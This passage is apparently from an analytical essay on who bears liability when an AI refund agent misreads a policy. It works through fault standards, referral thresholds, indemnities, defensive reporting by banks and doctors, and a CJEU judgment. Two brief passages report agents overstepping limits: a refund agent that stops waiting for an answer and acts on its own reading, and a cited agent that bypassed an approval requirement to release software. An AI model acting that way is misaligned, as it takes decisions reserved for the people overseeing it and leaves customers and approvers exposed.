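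This could decide the refund case. If "within 30 days of delivery" is a term of the contract of sale and both readings remain plausible, the second parcel counts because that reading favours the customer. A careful agent should therefore give the customer the benefit of a real doubt about a retailer's standard terms, and it doesn't need to be 90% sure of the more generous reading before paying. The retailer might still want to know what the manager intended, but the agent shouldn't refuse the refund because of an unstated intention.

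*Contra proferentem* doesn't apply to an internal rule that customers never agreed to, and English courts give it little weight in contracts between businesses of similar strength. A small seller that had to accept a marketplace's standard terms has a better argument for it than a large chain that negotiated them. Courts also use the doctrine only to decide what a term means, not whether the agent should have asked about it.

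The economic case for holding the policy owner responsible comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued for placing losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can most cheaply reduce the total cost of accidents and their prevention. He and Jon Hirschoff later described this party as the one best placed to decide whether prevention is worthwhile and to act on that decision.

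Suppose correcting the rule costs $100 in staff time (another made-up figure). The correction would settle the question for every later order. Referring 50 orders separately would cost $2,000, and retraining a model to recognize one retailer's ambiguity would make no sense. Once the policy owner knows about the problem, it is clearly the cheapest cost avoider.

Before then, the comparison is less clear. A manager who tried to anticipate every odd delivery would write a very long policy and still miss some cases. Organizations also leave some rules vague on purpose, so that staff can be generous when a case deserves it. The policy owner often learns about a gap only when somebody refers a question, so a deployer whose agent never asks keeps the owner from finding out.

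This suggests dividing responsibility according to when the policy owner has notice of a gap in the policy. Until then, the deployer should answer for a failure to refer a question, because a referral is the easiest way to expose the gap. Once the policy owner has had notice and a reasonable time to reply, most of the responsibility should move to the policy owner. Notice can come from customers' complaints as well as from formal referrals.

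### One company or several

In the original example, the returns manager works for the retailer, so the deployer and the policy owner are the same legal person. The customer has no reason to care which department was at fault, and the retailer cannot sue itself. The retailer might in theory recover the damages from an employee. In 1957, an English employer's insurers sued in the employer's name, and the House of Lords allowed them to reclaim damages from a driver who had negligently injured a colleague. Insurers then agreed not to pursue such claims in ordinary cases.

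Companies have to use budgets and reviews to assign responsibility internally. The retailer can charge a wrong refusal to the operations team if that team weakened the referral settings, or to the returns department if it had left the question unanswered. Without such charges, the operations team gets credit for a fast queue while the retailer pays for the mistakes from a central account. The retailer should also record delays and missing guidance, since reviewers who look only at the agent's last step will usually blame the configuration.

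Responsibility becomes a legal matter when the policy belongs to another organization:

- An insurer hires a claims company, whose agent decides what the insurance policy covers.
- A franchisor writes the refund policy that its franchisees must follow.
- A client gives its rules to an outside call centre, which runs the agent.
- A marketplace sets the returns policy for independent sellers.

In these arrangements, the party that made the promise to the customer should pay first, whether or not it deployed the agent, because the customer can identify that party and can usually enforce the contract without proving fault. A policyholder has a contract with the insurer, so the insurer must pay a valid claim even though the claims company ran the agent. In the call-centre example, the customer's contract is with the client. A marketplace customer usually buys from the seller, which also runs the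 agent.

That party may then try to recover some or all of the money. The Singapore working group discussed a similar arrangement, in which the law names one company to compensate the victim and that company then seeks shares from the others. Members thought this would spare victims a technical dispute, but they expected the company to be hard to choose. For refunds and insurance claims, the contract often identifies the company, but that doesn't help a stranger such as the storage company that Alice's agent hacked.

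### Three ways to lose the same $400

A company that has compensated a victim can recover money from others mainly through contribution or indemnity. Contribution is a share of the compensation that a court orders another liable party to pay. Under Britain's Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, that party must be liable to the victim for the same damage, and the court sets a share it considers just and equitable, up to the whole amount. Indemnity usually rests on a contract in which one party promises to cover the other's loss.

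The seller of a coffee machine can claim contribution from a developer only if the developer is also liable to the customer. That is a serious obstacle here because the customer's loss is purely financial, and courts are reluctant to impose a duty of care for such losses between strangers. A seller that wants to recover from the developer therefore needs a contract with the developer that gives it that right.

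Suppose an independent seller runs the agent, a software company developed it, and a marketplace owns the returns policy. The agent refuses the refund on 8 April, the marketplace later decides that the second parcel counts, and the seller pays the customer $400. The divisions below are illustrations, not predictions of what a court would award.

The seller had told the agent to refer every split delivery to the marketplace, and had tested the instruction before launch. The log shows that the agent received the instruction but refused the refund without referring the case. The developer should bear the whole $400 because the model failed to follow a sound instruction.

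The contract determines how hard this is to obtain, because in it the two companies have in effect chosen between strict liability and negligence. If the developer promised to cover losses whenever the agent disobeys a documented instruction (strict liability), the seller needs only the instruction, the log and proof of payment. If it promised only reasonable care (negligence), the seller must show what was wrong with the training or testing, which would cost far more than $400.

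The seller can recover less if its own conduct contributed to the loss. If the seller saw the agent fail to follow the same instruction in March and kept using it, the developer might fairly pay only $200. The result could be similar if the developer had disclosed the one-in-50 failure rate and the seller could easily have blocked automatic refusals for split orders. The refund software can enforce such a block even when the model fails to follow its instructions.

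A cap on the indemnity matters more as the losses grow. If the agent wrongly refuses 50 customers, the seller owes $20,000. If the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees of $5,000, the seller bears the other $15,000. A&O Shearman calls this the "squeezed middle", where a company is liable to its customers but cannot pass the loss to its suppliers.

**The deployer loosens the rule to shorten the queue.** The developer's agent works as described, and the marketplace answers questions within a day. The seller has 200 questions waiting, so it lowers the referral threshold from 90% to 70%. The agent is 80% confident about the split delivery, so it refuses the refund. Under the old threshold, it would have referred the question.

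The seller should bear the whole $400. If the agent is right on 80% of the 200 questions, the change saves $8,000 in referrals but causes an expected $16,000 in losses. Neither the developer nor the marketplace caused that choice. If the marketplace pays the customer under a buyer guarantee, it should be able to recover the $400 from the seller.

But a long queue can justify a lower threshold. If the wait raises the real cost of a referral from $40 to $120, the Hand formula gives the 70% threshold the seller chose. A court would then need to know who created the queue. The seller remains responsible if it never gave its staff time to send the questions. If the marketplace left two people to answer thousands of sellers, the seller has a good argument that the marketplace should share the loss.

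**The policy owner leaves the question unanswered.** On 18 March, the seller asks the marketplace which parcel starts the 30-day period. The marketplace's terms promise an answer within five working days, but none has come by 8 April, when the customer's request arrives. The agent decides that it has waited long enough.

The marketplace should bear most of the loss, because it knew about the gap and could have closed it with a short reply. The seller should still bear some, because the customer had asked in time on the more generous reading, and the agent could have kept the request open so that the customer didn't lose that right. An agent isn't authorized to choose an answer just because it hasn't received one. The Singapore paper gives a related example in which an agent bypassed an approval requirement and released a software change while the head of engineering, who had to approve it,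 was off work in another time zone.

A reasonable division might be $300 for the marketplace and $100 for the seller. If the marketplace has promised refunds directly to buyers, both companies may be liable to the buyer, and a court could order contribution. Otherwise the seller has to rely on the promise of an answer within five working days.

A better contract would specify what happens if the marketplace does not answer by the deadline. The seller could then act on any reading that was not clearly untenable, and the marketplace would cover the loss if it later rejected that reading. This would hold the seller to a manifest-error standard and make the marketplace strictly liable for its delay. The indemnity should exclude clearly untenable readings because otherwise the seller could choose whichever reading saved it money.

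| What went wrong | Without an indemnity | With a suitable indemnity |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignored a sound rule | Seller bears $400, unless the developer also owed the customer a duty or broke its contract | Developer bears $400, up to any cap |
| The seller loosened the rule | Seller bears $400 | Seller bears $400 |
| The marketplace did not answer | Marketplace bears $300 and seller $100, if both were liable to the customer | Marketplace bears $400, if the seller's reading was reasonable |

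Causation can be hard to establish when two failures occur together. Suppose the seller has lowered the threshold to 70%, and the agent reports 95% confidence when its real accuracy is 80%. The reported 95% would also have cleared the old threshold, and an accurate report of 80% would still have cleared the new one. Each company can therefore argue that the refusal would have happened without its own mistake.

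English courts sometimes allow a claim if a breach made a "material contribution" to the harm. Mills & Reeve describe this as covering harm that would have occurred in any event, which fits the example. Mishcon de Reya describe a narrower rule, which covers contributions that were neither necessary nor sufficient by themselves. That rule would exclude the example, because each failure was sufficient. A contract could avoid the argument by splitting the loss equally, at $200 each, whenever the log records both faults.

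The companies would also need a cheap way to settle such claims, since few would hire lawyers to argue over $200. They could exchange logs every quarter and settle all the wrong refusals together. Each log entry would need to record the referral instruction in force, the agent's reported confidence, and the dates of any question to the policy owner and the reply.

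## How each standard changes the number of referrals: a worked example

A company that has to pay for wrong readings can pay less by having its agent ask more often. How much more often the agent asks depends on the fault standard and on who pays for the questions. The figures below are illustrative.

The refund agent faces 1,000 interpretive questions, each affecting one customer. As before, a wrong reading costs $400 and a referral costs $40. For now, we assume that the agent's confidence is accurate, that the manager always answers correctly, and that customers bear their own losses unless a liability rule shifts those losses.

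| Agent's confidence | Questions | Mistakes if it never asks | Loss from those mistakes | Cost of referring the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 6 | $2,400 | $24,000 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 10 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| 0.80 | 120 | 24 | $9,600 | $4,800 |
| 0.60 | 80 | 32 | $12,800 | $3,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 72 | $28,800 | $40,000 |

Never asking costs $28,800, and customers pay all of it. Always asking prevents every mistake but costs $40,000. The cheapest policy uses the Hand formula's 90% threshold and refers only the two lowest groups. Its referrals cost $8,000 and the 16 remaining mistakes cost $6,400, for a total of $14,400.

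### Who pays for the question

Under loss-based strict liability, a retailer whose own manager answers the questions expects to pay $20 in compensation for each question the agent settles in the 0.95 group. Asking the manager would cost $40, so the retailer doesn't refer those questions. It refers the two lowest groups, where it would otherwise expect to pay $80 and $160 per question. The total is $14,400.

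Now suppose that an independent seller on a marketplace runs the agent and bears only $10 of the cost of each referral. The marketplace's staff and the waiting customer bear the other $30. The expected compensation of $20 per case now exceeds the seller's $10 share, so the seller refers the 0.95 group too. The 200 extra referrals cost the seller $2,000 and save it $4,000 in compensation. But their full cost is $8,000, so the total rises to $18,400.

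A negligence standard with a known line at 0.90 avoids this. Above the line, the seller owes nothing for a mistake, so it has no reason to spend even $10 on asking. Below the line, asking costs less than paying for mistakes. The retailer and the seller both refer 200 questions, and the total is $14,400 either way. But customers now bear $6,400 of that total, so the retailer's own bill falls from $14,400 to $8,000, the discount that worried Shavell.

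Finally, suppose the manifest-error standard applies only to the 0.60 group. For questions in the other groups, the retailer has no financial reason to spend $40 to spare a customer an expected loss of $80, and the seller has no financial reason to spend even $10. Each business therefore refers only the 80 questions in the 0.60 group. The agent makes 40 mistakes in the other groups, and in the retailer's case the referrals and mistakes cost $19,200 in total.

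| Rule | Who runs the agent | Questions referred | Mistakes left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Either | 0 | 72 | $28,800 |
| Strict liability | Retailer, bearing $40 per referral | 200 | 16 | $14,400 |
| Strict liability | Seller, bearing $10 | 400 | 6 | $18,400 |
| Negligence, known line at 0.90 | Either | 200 | 16 | $14,400 |
| Manifest error | Either | 80 | 40 | $19,200 |

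The small gap between $18,400 and $19,200 is little evidence of whether asking too much or asking too little is worse in general. Each needless referral in the 0.95 group wastes $20, and each missing referral in the 0.80 group wastes $40. If the 0.95 group had more than 240 questions instead of 200, the seller's excess referrals would cost more than the missing ones. An organization would have to know its own mix of questions to tell which is worse for it.

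Under breach-based strict liability, even the retailer will refer 400 questions if a reviewer counts the 0.95 group as open and the penalty for each breach exceeds $40.

### When nobody knows where the line is

Courts do not announce a line at 0.90. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a court, perhaps influenced by hindsight, will call a mistake in the 0.95 group careless. The expected liability for not referring a question in that group is 60% of $20, or $12. Referring it costs the seller only $10, so the seller refers the whole group, and the total is $18,400 again. The seller would refer the group at any chance above 50%.

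The retailer still won't refer that group, because asking costs it $40 and liability would cost it only $20 even if it were certain. In this example, a vague line causes excess referrals only when someone else pays part of the cost of asking. A vague line can also cause the retailer to make too few referrals. Suppose some customers don't sue and some courts are lenient, so that a mistake in the 0.80 group has only a 40% chance of leading to a payment. The expected liability is then $32, which is less than the cost of asking, so the retailer stops referring that group and the total rises to $19,200.

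*Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) is the classic analysis of this problem. An earlier working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), works through the mathematics. In the working paper, a defendant chooses how much risk to run, *x*, without knowing how much a court will allow. For the retailer, *x* might be how lightly it tests its agent before launch. *L*(*x*) is the expected harm to others, and *F*(*x*) is the chance that a court will find the risk excessive. A defendant found careless pays for all the harm, so it expects to pay *F*(*x*) · *L*(*x*).

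Let *x*₀ be the level of risk that is best for everyone together. From there, the defendant's gain from running slightly more risk is

[1 − *F*(*x*₀)] · *L*′(*x*₀) − *F*′(*x*₀) · *L*(*x*₀),

where *L*′ is the extra harm per unit of risk and *F*′ is the extra chance of liability. The first term encourages too little care, since the defendant may escape paying for the extra harm. The second encourages too much, since a little more care improves the chance of paying nothing at all. If the whole expression is positive, the defendant takes too little care, and if it is negative, too much.

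Suppose the retailer refers the two lowest groups, which leaves 16 mistakes that cost customers $6,400 in total. Extra testing would cost $1,500 and prevent two of them, saving customers $800, so it isn't worth buying. But suppose the testing also cuts the chance that a court finds the retailer's setup careless from 50% to 20%. The retailer's expected liability then falls by $2,080, from $3,200 to $1,120, so it buys the testing.

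Different figures give the opposite result. If the testing costs only $600, it is worth buying to save customers $800. But if courts disagree so much that testing only cuts the chance of liability from 50% to 48%, the retailer saves only $512, so it doesn't buy the testing.

Calfee and Craswell show that the two effects need not cancel out, even when courts' errors are spread evenly around the right standard. Too much care is the more likely result, unless proper care leaves so little expected harm that there is hardly any liability to escape. Risk aversion pushes further towards too much care. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, an encyclopedia entry on this literature, likewise concludes that too much care generally wins unless decision-makers' views vary greatly.

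Much of this depends on making a careless defendant pay for harm that care would not have prevented. Schwartz explains an objection by the legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady using Kahan's example of a fence around a cricket ground. Suppose a ten-foot fence is best, but every court wrongly demands eleven feet. If the owner must pay only for balls that an eleven-foot fence would have stopped, the extra foot costs more than the liability it avoids. The owner therefore builds the ten-foot fence and pays for the few balls that the extra foot would have stopped. Under this rule, a court's errors can lead to too little care but never to too much.

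The retailer's testing works the same way. If it must pay only for the mistakes that the required testing would have prevented, the extra testing reduces its expected liability by 50% of $800, or $400. It won't pay $1,500 for that, or even $500, although testing at $500 would be worthwhile.

Schwartz finds the Kahan and Grady rule persuasive in principle, but suspects that courts ignore it when they can't tell which harm care would have prevented. A missing referral is easy to trace, because the log shows that the agent didn't ask and the manager can say what the answer would have been. It is much harder to show which of 16 wrong refusals a better test would have caught. Uncertainty is therefore more likely to cause excess spending on testing and documentation than excess referrals, at least for a retailer that pays for its own questions.

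A referral is also a yes-or-no choice. Schwartz describes a separate group of models in which people either comply with a rule or break it. In these models, legal errors of both kinds make complying less attractive. For example, wrongly blaming a retailer whose agent did ask reduces the benefit of asking. The result is always too little compliance, never too much. These models leave out the seller's problem because they assume that whoever complies pays the full cost of complying.

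The distinction affects damages too. The usual remedy for defendants who sometimes escape liability is to divide the harm by the chance of having to pay. If a mistake in the 0.80 group leads to a payment 40% of the time, the award would rise from $400 to $1,000. The retailer's expected liability would return to $80 per question, and it would start asking again. Calfee and Craswell find that a related calculation gives the right award for a choice between two options, but too high an award for a choice of degree when the defendant pays for all the harm. For a choice of degree, the best award may even be less than the actual harm. A court that raised awards to make the agent ask could also lead the retailer to do more needless testing.

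A clear line would avoid the conflict. With a 60% chance of liability in the 0.95 group, the retailer refers no extra questions but expects to pay $2,400 for mistakes there. It might therefore accept a slightly stricter line in exchange for certainty. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large, well-advised companies often accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear.

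Real defendants may not behave this way. Schwartz wrote in 1998 that there was no evidence on how often courts make these errors or how defendants respond to them, and that the theory had produced no useful predictions. A later article, *Probabilistic Compliance*, still calls the ambiguous link between legal uncertainty and deterrence "largely undeveloped". It sets the deterrence model aside and argues that less uncertainty tends to produce more compliant positions.

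### An overconfident agent

So far the agent has known how reliable it is. Suppose instead that it believes the reliability of its 0.80 group is 0.95, a kind of overconfidence that *Act or Escalate?* found to be common. Under strict liability, the retailer now expects to pay $20 for each of those questions but will pay $80 on average. Because of this wrong estimate, it refers only the 0.60 group, even though strict liability gives it reason to refer both. The total is $19,200, the same as under the manifest-error standard.

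The seller does slightly better. At $10 per referral, it refers everything the agent reports at 0.95, which now includes the 120 questions that need an answer. Its total remains $18,400. Pricing referrals too low wastes money when the agent is accurate, but here it partly offsets the agent's overconfidence.

The retailer could find the problem by checking past decisions. The agent reports 0.95 confidence on 320 questions but gets only 286 of them right, or about 89%. The expected loss per question is $42.50, just above the cost of asking. A retailer that knew this would refer all 320, reducing the total from $19,200 to $18,400. To get back to $14,400, it would need a model that can tell the two groups apart, which on these figures is worth $4,000 per 1,000 questions.

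Strict liability gives the retailer a reason to make this check, because the retailer pays for the 24 extra mistakes. The manifest-error standard gives it no such reason. A negligence standard does only if the court looks at how often the agent is actually right, not at the 0.95 the agent reported.

### What a place in the queue costs

The example has so far priced every referral at $40. That is reasonable if the manager has time to spare, but each question the manager answers delays the others.

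Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this problem for several agents that share one person. In their running example, each agent handles a different purchase for a procurement manager and lacks one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, an agent can search old records for the requirement, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also submit a question to the manager, who is only sometimes available and answers at most one question per period. The agent can keep searching after it asks, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. The aim is to minimize the combined penalty for delay, searches, interruptions and answers.

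Their most striking result is that no priority score based on one task alone can always pick the right question to answer first. They prove it with an example in which the manager is always available:

- Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, but has a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records.
- Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance.
- Task C has a delay cost of 0.5 and can get its answer only from the manager.

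If only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A first, because the expected total cost is 6.100, compared with 6.135 for answering B first. If C joins them, the manager should answer B first, for 7.360 compared with 7.650, even though nothing about A or B has changed. While the manager answers B, A will probably find its own answer, which would free the manager to answer C next. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting.

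In a simpler case, agents can't find their answers or do any more work while they wait. If the manager is available with probability *a* in each period, answering one question delays the next by 1/*a* periods on average. The extra cost of having two tasks share the manager is the smaller of their delay costs, divided by *a*. Wang and colleagues call this the pairwise price of shared attention. If the delay costs are 4 and 1 and the manager is available half the time, the price is 2.

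Calculating the best policy exactly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so the paper proposes an approximation. It solves each task and each pair of tasks exactly, adds up the resulting single-task and pairwise costs, and picks the step with the lowest estimated total. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07% above the best possible. Its cost was also on average 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules: always ask about the most important task, always ask in random order, or search once and then ask.

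Most of that saving came from handling each task sensibly rather than from accounting for the queue. Compared with a policy that made the same calculation but ignored the other tasks, the saving averaged only 1.1%. The queue mattered more in a separate set of larger simulations, where the saving over that policy rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. A retailer with a few open questions can probably ignore the queue, but a marketplace serving thousands of sellers needs to account for it.

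Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents do the procurement work, in ten sets of four tasks for each setting. When the manager was rarely available and searches were expensive, agents following the policy that ignored the queue asked all four questions without searching. Agents following Wang and colleagues' policy searched 3.6 times and asked 3.0 questions on average, and their costs were 11.2% lower. The saving varied widely between sets because it depended on when the manager happened to be free. The average saving predicted by the researchers' model was similar, at 9.4%.

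Asking more questions is sometimes better. An agent with other work to do may be right to ask at once and do that work while it waits, whereas an otherwise identical agent with nothing else to do should search first. In one of the paper's examples, the manager's chance of having to answer under the best policy rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has an extra unit of work. A reviewer who judged the refund agent by its number of referrals would overlook the effect of its other work.

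The model's agents never act on a guess, and every answer they receive or find is correct, so the model includes the cost of asking but not the cost of a wrong reading. The refund example can supply the missing cost. Suppose a day's wait costs each customer $5, and the manager can answer one question on half of all days. Each new referral then adds $10 for every question already waiting. With six questions in the queue, this adds $60 to the original $40, so a referral costs $100 and the threshold falls from 90% to 75%.

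At that price, the best policy is to refer only the 0.60 group, for a total of $24,000. The manifest-error standard, which led to too few referrals when the manager was free, now produces the right number. Strict liability does too, provided the retailer counts the whole $100. But if the retailer still pays only $10 per referral, it refers 400 questions, and the total reaches $42,400, far more than the $28,800 cost of never asking. The total would be even higher if so many referrals lengthened the queue beyond six, as they would be expected to do.

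If a marketplace charged sellers a flat fee that brought their cost per referral to $40, they would not refer the 0.95 group. They would still refer the 0.80 group to avoid an expected $80 in compensation, and the total would be $26,400. The total would fall to $24,000 only if the fee rose by $10 for each question already in the queue.

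## Whether fear of liability makes people and firms refer too much

The seller in the worked example asks too many questions because it pays only $10 of a $40 cost. Banks are in a similar position when they report suspected money laundering. A report takes a compliance officer half an hour to three hours, and investigators then have to read it. The US government fines banks that fail to report a laundering transaction, but not banks that report an innocent customer. Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, was one of the innocent customers reported this way.

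Penalties this lopsided could produce defensive referrals, which people make to avoid blame even though the expected benefit is too small to justify them. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from banks, doctors and judges.

Each American bank has to decide how much doubt is enough to file a report, because regulators deliberately left the word "suspicious" vague so that launderers couldn't plan around a fixed rule. Anyone deciding whether to refer a question has to make a similar judgment, although a referral is about what a rule means and a bank's report is mostly about what a customer did.

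### How heavy fines can make reports useless

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006) gives the standard account of over-reporting. In its model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction and receives a signal that is usually right. The bank can't pass on everything it knows, so the government learns only whether the bank filed a report. The government then decides how hard to investigate reported and unreported transactions. If it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

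Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 transactions are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. Then 180 transactions look suspicious, and half of those are laundering. Of the 820 that look clean, ten are laundering. If the bank reports only the 180 suspicious transactions, the government can concentrate on them. If the government then uncovers 82% of the laundering among reported transactions and 2% among the rest, it catches 74 of the 100 cases.

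Now consider the bank's choice about a transaction that looks clean. Filing a report costs $60. Without a report, the bank pays the fine only if the transaction is laundering (10 chances in 820) and the government finds out (2%). The bank will therefore report even clean-looking transactions once the fine *F* is large enough that

*F* > *c* / (*β*₀ · *I*₀),

where *c* is the cost of filing, *β*₀ the chance that a clean-looking transaction is laundering, and *I*₀ the chance that the government uncovers it. Here the limit is $246,000.

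Above that limit, the bank reports all 1,000 transactions. One report in ten now concerns laundering, which the government already knew was the rate among all transactions, so it has to spread its effort evenly. With the same investigation costs, it catches only about 16 cases. It would catch just as many if the bank reported nothing, and the bank would save the cost of monitoring and filing.

A fine can also be too small. If monitoring costs the bank $7.20 per transaction, it won't monitor if the fine is below $10,000. If the fine is between $10,000 and $246,000, the bank reports selectively.

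When laundering becomes more harmful, the government has reason to investigate harder. This raises *I*₀, which under the formula lowers the largest safe fine. Takáts concludes that increasing fines under the Patriot Act, after the attacks of September 2001, may have been a mistake, though an intuitive one.

He compares the model with American data. Fines and restitution for money laundering increased sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN, the government agency that receives the reports, imposed $0.1 million in fines for missed reports in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN worried that banks saw filing more reports as "the key to avoiding regulatory and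 criminal scrutiny", whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

This evidence fits the model, but it is thin. Fines rose across the whole country, so there is no group of banks with unchanged fines for comparison. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001. Takáts also has to assume that the amount of laundering stayed about the same, although he accepts that nobody can estimate it precisely. He describes the evidence as scattered and offers his remedies as suggestions.

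The simplest remedy is to lower the fines. Another is a "safe harbour", a period in which supervisors promise not to fine banks that report well. A third is to charge banks a fee for each report, which raises *c* and so allows a larger fine without causing banks to report too much. In the model, a high enough fee always allows the government to obtain selective reports. The government could return the money to the industry, as long as each bank still paid more when it filed more reports.

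Under the fee, a bank would also pay for making everyone else's reports less informative. The marketplace's referral fee in the worked example covered staff time and waiting, but not this loss of information.

### Italian inspections and the Dutch exception

A study of Italian banks has the comparison group that the American data lack. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares how reporting changed over time at banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with how it changed at banks they did not inspect then or just before. Because the study compares changes, lasting differences between the banks shouldn't distort the result.

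Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if it led supervisors to take action, which could range from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. Both high-risk and low-quality reports increased. If the banks had simply been filing needless reports, only the low-quality ones should have increased.

The way Italian supervisors work may help to explain this. When inspectors find a suspicious transaction that a bank didn't report, they first ask the bank why, and they propose a penalty only if the explanation is inadequate. In Takáts's model, by contrast, a good reason for not reporting is no defence, because the bank can't prove afterwards what it knew at the time.

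The study doesn't refute Takáts, whose model also predicts that moderate pressure will improve reporting. Gara and colleagues had too little data to separate the effect of fines from that of letters, so they didn't test what very heavy fines do. An increase in good reports also doesn't show that the additional reports as a whole were worth reading. The researchers worked for the Bank of Italy and its financial intelligence unit, the two authorities whose inspections they evaluated.

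A later study of Italian banks is less encouraging. In 2009 Italy stopped relying on standard criteria for suspicious transactions and asked banks to judge the risk themselves, partly to reduce false alarms. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) uses data from 2009 to 2012 and concludes that false alarms probably increased. It also concludes that banks missed fewer cases of laundering, but it infers this from a model because nobody can count missed cases.

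In their model, some false alarms may be worth having, because the prospect of a report discourages launderers and the reporting threshold that discourages them most isn't necessarily the one that produces the fewest errors. A system with many false alarms could therefore still be an effective deterrent. This defence doesn't apply to the refund agent, since asking the manager about split deliveries doesn't deter anyone from a crime.

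The two Italian studies don't necessarily conflict. One compares inspected banks with uninspected ones, while the other describes the whole system after a change in the rules and covers mostly earlier years. Inspections could have improved reporting at individual banks even though the new rules had increased false alarms overall.

The Netherlands made a similar change with better results. According to dalla Pellegrina and colleagues, a 2009 study by Brigitte Unger and Frans van Waarden found that over-reporting fell and report quality improved there, while over-reporting increased in the United States. As Gara and colleagues summarize it, the Dutch authorities relied on educating banks, and the American authorities on harsh sanctions. This suggests that banks over-report partly because they don't know what the authorities want, which lower fines alone wouldn't fix. The comparison doesn't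 settle the matter, because the two countries differ in too many other ways.

### What doctors say and what they do

Doctors say that fear of being sued strongly affects how they practise. *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2005) surveyed specialists in Pennsylvania during a malpractice insurance crisis. Of the 824 who replied, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, and about half said they often referred patients to other specialists unnecessarily.

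These answers show what doctors believed, or wanted to say, about their own motives, and many had a stake in the political argument over malpractice law. A doctor who attributes a referral to fear of being sued might have made it anyway out of habit or ordinary caution. The 93% is also a share of doctors rather than of referral decisions, so a doctor who makes one defensive referral a year counts as much as one who makes them every day.

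To measure the effect, researchers need to compare patients who can sue with similar patients who can't. In *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared such patients in the US military health system. During the study period, active-duty service members couldn't sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital. Family members treated there could sue, as could service members treated at civilian hospitals. Patients who choose a military hospital may differ from those who don't, so Frakes and Gruber also used closures of hospitals on military bases, which pushed patients into civilian care regardless of their health.

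The study found suggestive evidence that immunity reduced inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The effect could be this size even if nearly every doctor sometimes acts defensively, as long as most of their decisions would have been the same without the threat of liability. The 5% estimate is a better guide than the survey to how much liability changes behaviour, although it measures hospital spending and not referrals.

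Fear of liability can also make people do less of something. In *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (2020), Frakes and Gruber used the same approach to study childbirth and found suggestive evidence that immunity increased caesarean sections. Doctors who could be sued may have avoided the operation because it can itself go wrong and lead to a claim. Asking a returns manager a question rarely creates a new risk of that kind, so liability is more likely to encourage asking.

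### Centro Petroli Roma

The best evidence about judges is an Italian case in which the court warned that the threat of liability could lead to defensive references.

Centro Petroli Roma, an energy company, had a licence to run a tax warehouse, where goods such as liquefied petroleum gas can be stored before excise duty is due. The customs agency suspended the licence because the warehouse no longer met the legal conditions. Italian law required every warehouse of this type to serve actual operational and supply needs. For a small one, at least 30% of deliveries over two years also had to be duty-exempt, unless it depended on another tax warehouse.

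The company challenged the suspension and lost. It appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, arguing that the conditions broke an EU directive on excise duty, and asked the Council to refer the question to the CJEU. The Council thought Italian law was compatible with EU law, but it referred the case anyway and asked the CJEU to clarify when an answer is clear enough for a national court not to refer.

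In December 2022 the CJEU explained the *acte clair* test but did not interpret the directive. The company then repeated its request. The Council still had no ruling on the directive, and Italian law could make its judges personally liable if they refused to refer, so in 2024 it referred the case to the CJEU again.

Italy's Law No 117 of 1988 contains the liability rule. The lawyer Giorgio Emanuele Degani explains in Wolters Kluwer's *The Contents of Highlights & Insights on European Taxation, Issue 8 2026* (2026) that the Council warned the rule could push top courts into making "defensive" references only to protect their members from claims for damages.

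On 11 June, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) held that judges may be personally liable only in exceptional cases, where they seriously violate the law, act arbitrarily or deny justice. If a top court gives reasons for not referring a question, its judges can't be liable merely for refusing the request. The reasons must explain why the answer is obvious and would also be obvious to other courts, but the judges don't have to prove that those courts would reach the same answer.

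Judges can use this protection because it does not require them to prove how courts elsewhere would read a provision, which Bobek considers impossible. Such a requirement would have left a nervous judge with good reason to refer. The judgment therefore reduces the pressure to make defensive references, though Degani notes that a national court remains free to refer a question even when the answer is obvious.

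On the warehouse itself, the CJEU held that countries may set conditions like Italy's if they are proportionate. But it found the "actual needs" condition vague and told the Council to make sure that it tests whether a warehouse is operating, and to check whether less restrictive rules would prevent tax evasion equally well. Degani calls this ruling a "yes, but" and criticizes the CJEU for leaving the hardest parts of the test undecided.

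So the second reference was useful, even if fear of liability helped to prompt it. The Council thought the Italian rules complied with EU law, but the CJEU agreed only on the condition that they were proportionate, which the Council must now examine. People can have a good reason to refer a question as well as a bad one. The process was slow, though. The case first reached Luxembourg in 2021, and five years later the Council still had to decide whether the rules met that condition.

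One case can't show how many references Italian judges make to protect themselves. Across the EU, critics more often complain that top courts make too few references, even though their governments may have to pay for manifest errors. Part of the difference may be that the state pays damages from the public budget, whereas the Italian judges feared having to pay damages themselves.

### The employee who sets the threshold

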